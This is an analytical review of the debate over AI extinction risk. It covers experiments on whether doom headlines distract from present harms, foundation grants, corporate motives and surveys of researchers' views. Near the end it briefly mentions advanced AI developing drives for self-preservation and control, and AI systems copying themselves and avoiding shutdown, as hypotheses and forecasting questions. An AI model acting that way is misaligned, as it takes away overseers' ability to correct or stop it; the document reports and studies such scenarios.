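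One paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading research on the AI safety community's forums. Eventually the student realises that this community is influencing companies, universities, the press and governments.

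Shazeda Ahmed described the funding in more detail in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. When her team began its research in 2022, the AI safety community was fairly small, but philanthropies and technology billionaires funded it generously. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, one of the largest sources, closed when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year. The community had its own think tanks, nonprofits and polling organisations. Ahmed also mentioned a pool of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. Much of the research appeared on forums without peer review, because the researchers thought the problem was too urgent to wait for it.

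Ahmed points out that 80,000 Hours used to recommend AI safety partly because few people worked on it. She thinks the field is no longer neglected, and asks what its members will do with the influence they have gained. She also wants its leading figures to say publicly what the world would lose if they are wrong, including money and careers.

This work shows that the idea of extinction risk did not spread through evidence alone. A close-knit group that relies on reputation can also repeat its own mistakes. To address that problem, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. But donors, fellowships and student societies can build a field around an idea whether or not it is true. Ahmed also found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", which is hard to reconcile with the view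 that the field is a front for business interests.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine the community working on present harms, so their study cannot show that AI safety took anything away from that work. Showing this would require comparing the two communities.

### Three experiments on public concern

If extinction stories distract the public, people who have just read some should worry less about present harms than people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests this in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included another 4,800 Americans.

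Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so the second experiment asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it happened. The third asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

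The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The *p* value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
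| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they made people slightly more worried. Only the 0.42-point fall in worry in the second experiment favours the distraction argument. That result just missed statistical significance and did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample.

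Participants in the third experiment also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The experiments are large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so the result deserves more weight than anyone's impression of the public mood. But participants read only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and answered soon afterward. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an editor with limited space has to choose between them. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

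### Policy and searches after the open letters

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher looked outside the laboratory for signs that extinction warnings had distracted from present harms. The researcher compared policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants before and after that spring's open letters, and found little sign of distraction. They acknowledged that each comparison is weak by itself, and disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

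The main policy evidence against the distraction argument was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

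Some British politicians did not share the summit's priorities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

A policy can also mention a topic without requiring much on it. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), O'Sullivan accepts that the executive order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination. He objects that its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models, who had to report technical information to the government, while warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance still depended on inadequate older laws. Ahmed points out that officials can finish only so many rules in a year, and she thinks the work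 on the order's provisions for dangerous models came at the expense of more ordinary regulation. Present harms clearly stayed on the agenda in 2023, but O'Sullivan and Ahmed have a reasonable case that the measures addressing them were weaker.

The search analysis tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from the general boom in AI. For each of 14 topics, such as "algorithmic bias" or the name of a prominent critic, it estimated roughly

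interest in the topic = *a* + *b* × interest in extinction risk + *c* × interest in AI generally + everything else

A negative *b* would suggest that extinction talk draws people away from the topic. The estimate of *b* was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics. For each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction, searches for Bender appeared to rise by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

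These estimates are only right if "everything else" affects the topic and extinction risk separately, and it probably doesn't. When a television programme interviews Hinton and then Bender, viewers may look up both extinction and Bender, and in the model it will wrongly appear that interest in one caused interest in the other. A copyright lawsuit that pushed extinction off the front pages would wrongly make interest in one appear to reduce interest in the other. The simpler comparison of searches before and after the spring shows interest in copyright and AI ethics rising by at least one standard deviation, but the AI boom alone could have caused that.

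Several well-known critics, including Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during or after the wave of extinction coverage. But some of those followers may have come for the attacks on doomsday predictions and learned little about present harms such as biased hiring software, so follower counts are a poor measure of attention to those harms.

### Grants to groups working on present harms

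The grant records are more useful, because the critics said they would lose funding. The Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation are major funders of groups that work on present harms. The table compares their 2021 and 2023 grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

| Funder and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
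| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million | none listed |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $0.50 million over 2 years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00 million over 2 years | none listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.35 million over 2 years |
| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

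Whenever a foundation gave to the same group in both years, the later grant was worth more per year. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the open letters. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable.

So the extinction debate did not cause a sudden collapse in funding for these three groups. But their total funding rose by only 7% between 2021 and 2023, while public interest in AI grew rapidly. A critic could fairly say that the groups would have received much more if donors had not been thinking about extinction, which would count as crowding out even though the total grew.

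The records also stop too early. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have begun before the letters, and any change in priorities would show up mainly in later years. A better test would follow the same foundations and recipients through 2026 and add foundations that began funding AI work after 2023, since new donors choosing between the two causes are the most likely to respond to the debate.

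### Why funders can differ from the public

The experiments on headlines do not supply this missing evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simple claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but says it leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Because funders have limited budgets, extinction warnings can draw money away from work on present harms without making anyone less concerned about those harms, and a survey of concerns would miss the effect. If a foundation spends its entire AI budget of $20 million a year on present harms and its board then moves $5 million to extinction risk, work on present harms loses $5 million, even if every board member is as worried about bias as before.

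Very few people make funding decisions, too. If three large donors change their minds, a field can grow or shrink without any change in the average opinion of 10,800 members of the public. Ahmed's account of a small community with rich backers is therefore compatible with the experimental result.

The distraction argument also depends on what the money would otherwise have funded. Donors in effective altruism have supported causes such as deworming medicine for children in Kenya. If they had never heard of AI risk, many might have given more to deworming and nothing to the Algorithmic Justice League. In that case, their shift to AI risk would have taken a good deal of money from global health and very little from AI ethics. The argument is more convincing where AI risk and AI ethics compete for the same resources, such as a government's AI research budget, a university's computer science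 posts or a legislature's time.

People can be harder to replace than money. O'Sullivan argues that young researchers choose to work on superintelligence over present harms because that is where the funding and prestige are. This is probably true of some, but others would have built commercial software if AI safety had not existed, so their choice takes no one away from work on present harms.

Even proof that extinction warnings had drawn money away from present harms would not show that the shift was wrong, because that depends on how likely extinction is. The 2023 analysis ended with this point and a recommendation that both camps spend more time on the size of the risks and less on who was distracting whom.

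### What companies might gain

Some critics argue that extinction warnings serve AI companies' interests in several ways. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that the product is capable enough to do office work. Talk of extinction may distract reporters from a company's treatment of workers or its pollution. And if governments decide that only trustworthy firms should build powerful AI, the existing firms may be the only ones that qualify.

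O'Sullivan mostly argues that the warnings bring companies power and investment. He writes that company leaders who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". Investors may forgive a firm for not making a profit if it is building the last invention people will ever need, and O'Sullivan thinks this helps explain Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. He adds that a safety team working on extinction can make ordinary regulation look trivial.

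He cites as support the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. The episode suggests that commercial interests can defeat a board that tries to restrain a company. But it is weak evidence of why people at OpenAI warn about extinction, and Microsoft had good reasons to invest in a leading maker of language models whether or not it believed in superintelligence.

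The argument became popular again in autumn 2026, after a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* that October, Ball complains that journalists treated Coxon as an authority only because he had helped build the technology. He quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says the myth draws on much older stories about thinking machines.

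Ball thinks the companies have promoted the myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. He does not accuse them of lying or plotting, so evidence that company leaders are sincere does not refute his argument.

Eryk Salvaggio argues in an essay for Tech Policy Press that saying AI is six to ten years from superhuman ability does harm even when said without bad intentions, because it encourages people to trust today's fragile systems with work they can't do. He also thinks lawmakers find existential risk persuasive because decades of science fiction have prepared them for it, while talk about corporate power strikes them as political.

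Technology companies have also used the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had called debating takeover by a superintelligent AGI "an absurd use of our time." Both may have been sincere, but companies that want to avoid strict rules on powerful models also have a motive to call fear of those models a distraction. Anyone who dismisses extinction warnings because they serve companies would have to dismiss these reassurances for the same reason.

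### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the cynical versions of the argument. He first argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of AI researchers, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Bengio began campaigning publicly in 2023, the year Hinton left Google. LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, says he is not worried and now runs an AI company valued at $3 billion.

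Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. These departures are strong evidence that the people who left believe what they say, but weaker evidence that those who stayed do.

Alexander relies on history for those. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped organisations building AGI could be made to cooperate rather than race. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories working with an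 international body. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money.

A desire to promote Anthropic cannot explain what Amodei said eight years before he helped found it. Hedley's story also suggests that concern about catastrophe was sometimes an obstacle to making money. Alexander thinks a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and the regulatory version does look risky, because a company that tells lawmakers its product might kill everyone could get a ban instead of a licensing requirement that keeps out its rivals.

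The reply works well against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell software, but less well against the claim that a small community shaped the whole discussion. Many of those who left the companies went on to found or join safety nonprofits, which belong to the network that Ahmed and colleagues describe. They are independent of their former employers but share ideas and donors with many people still working there. Hinton and Bengio are better examples of independent judgement, because they became famous for other work long before they began to warn about extinction.

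### How a sincere warning can still benefit a firm

Alexander's evidence is about what people believe, but a firm can profit from a belief that its leaders hold sincerely. Anthropic has raised billions of dollars with a reputation as the AI company that takes safety seriously, and that reputation attracts customers, staff and investors even if its founders are entirely honest. Sincere leaders also choose which warnings to repeat and which remedies to support, and their company's interests probably sometimes influence those choices.

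The effect on competition depends on how governments write the rules. Suppose a new safety rule cost every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. The large company would gain an advantage even if it supported the rule only out of fear of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger in licensing.

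The obligations O'Sullivan criticises in Biden's executive order applied only to the largest models, those above a threshold of computing power. Most of the cost would have fallen on the biggest developers, and a start-up with a small model would have paid nothing. O'Sullivan is right that such a rule does little for a warehouse worker, but it also does little to protect large firms from small competitors.

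It is harder to judge whether proposals to slow AI down serve the companies. By October 2026 company leaders had gone beyond warnings and were suggesting that developers coordinate to slow progress. A slowdown would delay products the companies hope to sell, which seems to count against a cynical motive. But if it also bound rivals, it could protect a company that was already ahead and spare it the expense of a race. Whether a particular proposal favours large firms depends on who must slow down, who is exempt and whether a newcomer could still catch up.

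## The case that doubt among researchers has social causes

People who worry about AI have asked what the doubters stand to gain, just as critics of extinction warnings ask of those who issue them. AI researchers make their living from AI, so they may have reasons to think it safe that have little to do with the evidence. They may never have heard the arguments for concern, or they may keep quiet about their own concerns because they wrongly think their colleagues would disapprove. These explanations are all plausible, but some have better evidence than others, and some of that evidence applies equally well to people who are worried.

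### Yampolskiy's diagnosis

Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, made the fullest attempt to explain what causes doubt. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts about 35 objections into six classes and answers most of them in a few sentences each.

| Class | Example | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away to work on | Safety measures may take even longer to develop |
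| Technical | People can always turn a machine off | Computer viruses are much less capable, and people can't simply turn those off |
| AI safety | Nobody can study the problem before superintelligence exists | Researchers have already published a good deal on it |
| Ethical | Smarter beings should replace humanity | Most of humanity does not agree |
| Biased | Most AI researchers aren't worried | This misreports their views, and a vote can't settle a fact |
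| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent problems | Laws have not stopped hacking or spam |

Yampolskiy also suggests why people make these objections. Some skeptics have no training in the subject, and others are experts in a neighbouring one. He points out that an expert on cement doesn't necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go. Many skeptics have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments. AI researchers also have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on building AI without interference. Finally, he quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of their own worth, leading them to reject news of it even if it is true.

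Yampolskiy compares all this to the tobacco companies' assurances about cigarettes and to climate change denial, which delayed government action. One weakness of the comparison is that he defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", but that consensus is largely the AI safety community's, and many of its members joined because they were already worried. Climate scientists, by contrast, have a century of temperature records. When skeptics cite the opinion of most AI researchers, Yampolskiy replies that majorities are irrelevant, since two and two would make four even if every mathematician disagreed. But if majorities don't matter, disagreeing with his own consensus can't make someone a denier. He concedes that nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so he uses the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future systems.

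In the 2023 sequel, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy group the objections by the mistake they think each one involves. They call one category "Crux of Time Illusion", so readers are told that an objection is wrong before they see it. They are also inconsistent about motives. In the introduction they promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but they later say that nobody can comment in good faith on whether a skeptic has a hidden agenda.

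### What a cause can show

The main objection to this approach is that explaining why people believe something does not show that they are wrong. A researcher might doubt AI risk because her salary depends on AI, and AI might still be safe. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

Social causes can also explain why people believe in the risk. Safety researchers' salaries depend on there being a danger. Ahmed and colleagues described how the safety community recruits students and rewards them with funding and reputation. Anyone who believes their work may save humanity also has a flattering reason to keep believing it. Some AI researchers distrust the people who study the risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to answer a large survey of his field because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer"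 perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Causes still matter when someone has to decide how much to trust an expert's word. The weight of an expert's reassurance is

weight = P(expert says AI is safe, if it is safe) ÷ P(expert says AI is safe, if it is dangerous)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent expert would call AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. The expert is three times as likely to give this reassurance if AI is safe, so hearing it should triple a listener's odds that AI is safe. An expert whose career depends on AI might call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. That reassurance should raise the listener's odds by only about 6%, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous either. The same reasoning applies to a warning from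 someone whose job depends on AI being dangerous. It applies only to claims taken on trust, since anyone can check an argument without knowing who made it.

### Careers and funding

The evidence that self-interest produces doubt is mostly anecdotal. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers were concerned that a paper on how someone might deliberately design malicious AI could hurt funding for the field, and told its writers so. The worry had some basis, because AI had already been through "winters" in which funders lost interest after bold claims failed. But a researcher who wants less talk about a danger may still fully believe in it.

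If careers caused doubt, people who work for companies would probably doubt more than academics do. Field asked experts to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, which fits the theory, though fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry. But the industry group was also less inclined than the academics to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), whereas people protecting their products from costly precautions would presumably be more inclined to say so.

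*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Where respondents worked does seem to affect their views of companies. The longer 2022 version of the paper reports that 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Even this difference may only show that people who trust companies go to work for them. None of the ten strongest links the survey found between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions connected working in industry with views on AGI or catastrophe.

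### Misjudging colleagues

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge what most of the group believes. In a department where most people privately worry about AI, each might think the others would find the worry ridiculous, so nobody mentions it and everyone takes the silence as confirmation. Michael and colleagues describe how this could lead a young scientist to avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it. If this were common in AI safety, publishing a poll of researchers' views would be an easy remedy.

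The NLP survey was designed to detect such mistakes. It ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges such as 20–40%. Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses, using the midpoint of each range.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
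|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
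| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |

Researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling, so there was pluralistic ignorance in the field. They also underestimated how many colleagues expected AI to transform society. But they were almost exactly right about how many thought a catastrophe was plausible and how many thought AGI deserved priority.

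An accurate average can hide large individual errors. If half of a group guesses 10% and the other half guesses 70%, the average of 40% may be correct even though everyone is wrong by 30 points. The NLP researchers' guesses were typically about 20 points off across the whole survey, partly because the ranges were so wide. Those who said they were completely confident did worst. On whether governments should regulate NLP, the average guess was close to the true figure of 41%, yet 31% of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. Some researchers may therefore have kept quiet about AGI because they believed they were in a tiny minority, even though researchers on average did not make that mistake.

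The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and more than a third of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter, where people may be unusually aware of each other's opinions. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought best. Several respondents complained that nuclear war was too high a bar for catastrophe, so the 36% probably leaves out some people who were seriously worried about lesser harms. The survey also measured only what researchers thought their colleagues believed, not how they expected those colleagues to treat them. A student who knows that a third of the field considers catastrophe plausible might still expect the rest to ridicule a thesis about it.

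There is some evidence that people worried about AI risk misjudge how worried others are. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the probability of various threats to humanity. The participants most convinced of the risk from AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of it would be.

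### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Yampolskiy's claim that many skeptics don't know the literature is easier to test. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in March 2022, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer material written by people in their own field, with more technical content and less philosophy. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, had a language model extract the main objections, and turned the nine most important into statements for the experts in his survey to rate.

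Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Fifty-eight percent were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A third of the experts were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem.

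The experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Many experts didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views.

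People who knew the safety terms were more likely to be in the second cluster, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation.

In Field's survey, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of everyone else. But the familiar group contained only about 25 people, so roughly four of them agreed. Part of the gap may also arise because the group included AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where he carried out the survey himself. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many chose the work because they were worried about AI. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none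 of them agreed with the statement, then four of the other 17 did, or 24%, and the gap between the familiar and the unfamiliar would shrink from 26 percentage points to about 17.

Knowing a term is also a poor measure of having thought about the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is most of what "instrumental convergence" means, but far fewer knew the term well. Worry could also lead people to learn the terms, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning, so a skeptic could use Field's method to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

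An experiment is a better way to find out whether reading the arguments changes minds, and Field included one. He randomly gave each participant one of four passages:

- an excerpt from *Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, which explains the fear of misaligned AI
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
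- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as a control because it mentioned neither AGI nor extinction

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage produced a statistically significant change in their opinions. Field suggests that people have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. His sample was too small to establish that, since only 87 people, or about 22 per passage, got past the reading stage. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to measure the effect of their headlines, which moved opinion by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Field's study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

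A public event at Harvard in March 2026 changed newcomers' estimates of AI risk more than experts'. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion in which Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity keeps some people from worrying. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already around 50% before the talk, so the results are little evidence of how skeptics would react. Soares was also one of the two people who ran the survey.

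### Distance from the work

How confident people are in a technology may depend on how close they are to it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that this relationship is more complicated than trust simply increasing with knowledge.

Much of the evidence for the certainty trough came from the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, and were rather uncertain about them. People who relied on the figures without producing them were more confident. People who disliked the missiles or supported a rival technology were the most uncertain. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred bombers, and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips to form the trough, and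 then rises again.

Many AI researchers could be in the trough. Someone who builds a medical product on another company's model relies on that company's claim that the model is safe, but has never run the safety tests or seen them fail. Such a person could be sincere and technically skilled and still have too much confidence in the model. Field's averages roughly fit this explanation. On the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, academics averaged 2.93, industry professionals 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29.

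The averages fit the opposite theory just as well. The safety researchers may resemble Goldwater, with uncertainty that comes from opposing the technology. Uncertainty is high at both ends of MacKenzie's curve, so it doesn't show which end a person is at. The curve also applies only to some kinds of skepticism. Someone who thinks developers can control powerful AI has confidence in the technology, while someone who thinks language models will never be very capable has little, yet both may dismiss the risk of extinction.

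To test properly whether doubt has social causes, a researcher would have to choose a specific claim, such as that a company can shut down its own AI agents, and compare the views of the people who build the shutdown system with those of people who only use the agents and people who oppose them.

### Why argument rarely settles the matter

If doubt came mainly from ignorance, a long discussion with well-informed opponents should reduce it. Yampolskiy expects this, recommends education as the remedy, and writes that it is hard for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

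The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested this twice. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but by the end neither group had changed the other's views much.

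Karger and colleagues think this would be strange if both sides were carefully weighing the evidence. It would be less strange if both sides were looking to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely because nobody could soon check a forecast for 2100 and embarrass them. Karger and colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. That is suggestive, but someone who correctly expected danger only after AI became much more capable would make the same forecasts.

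Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whom to believe about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions that had answers by 2025. Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four tests, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no measurable connection with how dangerous they thought AI was.

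In July 2023 Alexander suggested that the stalemate arose instead because many participants had never encountered the arguments before and AI was only one of a dozen subjects they had to discuss. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second, more intensive study that the institute had already run that April and May. The study brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts to read, debate and forecast for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

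| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes some very severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humanity as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

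The skeptics barely changed their estimates, and the worried participants changed theirs only a little. Even that change was partly a response to events outside the study. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after GPT-4.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain the skeptics' position, since they did more work than their opponents and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. This counts against Yampolskiy's view that study produces agreement. However, the institute had picked these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, and ordinary researchers may be easier to persuade. Disagreement also tends to persist outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars in various fields who had worked on joint studies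 with their opponents clearly reported that anyone had changed their beliefs.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. A person's present estimate of catastrophe has to equal the average of what they would think after each possible answer:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, if no)

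In one illustration, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 25%. This would count as an unusually informative question. A comparable question for a skeptic who starts at 1% might raise the estimate to 3.37% or lower it to 0.41%, so even a very good question would leave the skeptic far below the worried person.

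One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 demonstrated one such danger, though the model neither copied itself nor resisted being turned off. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people for new forecasts.

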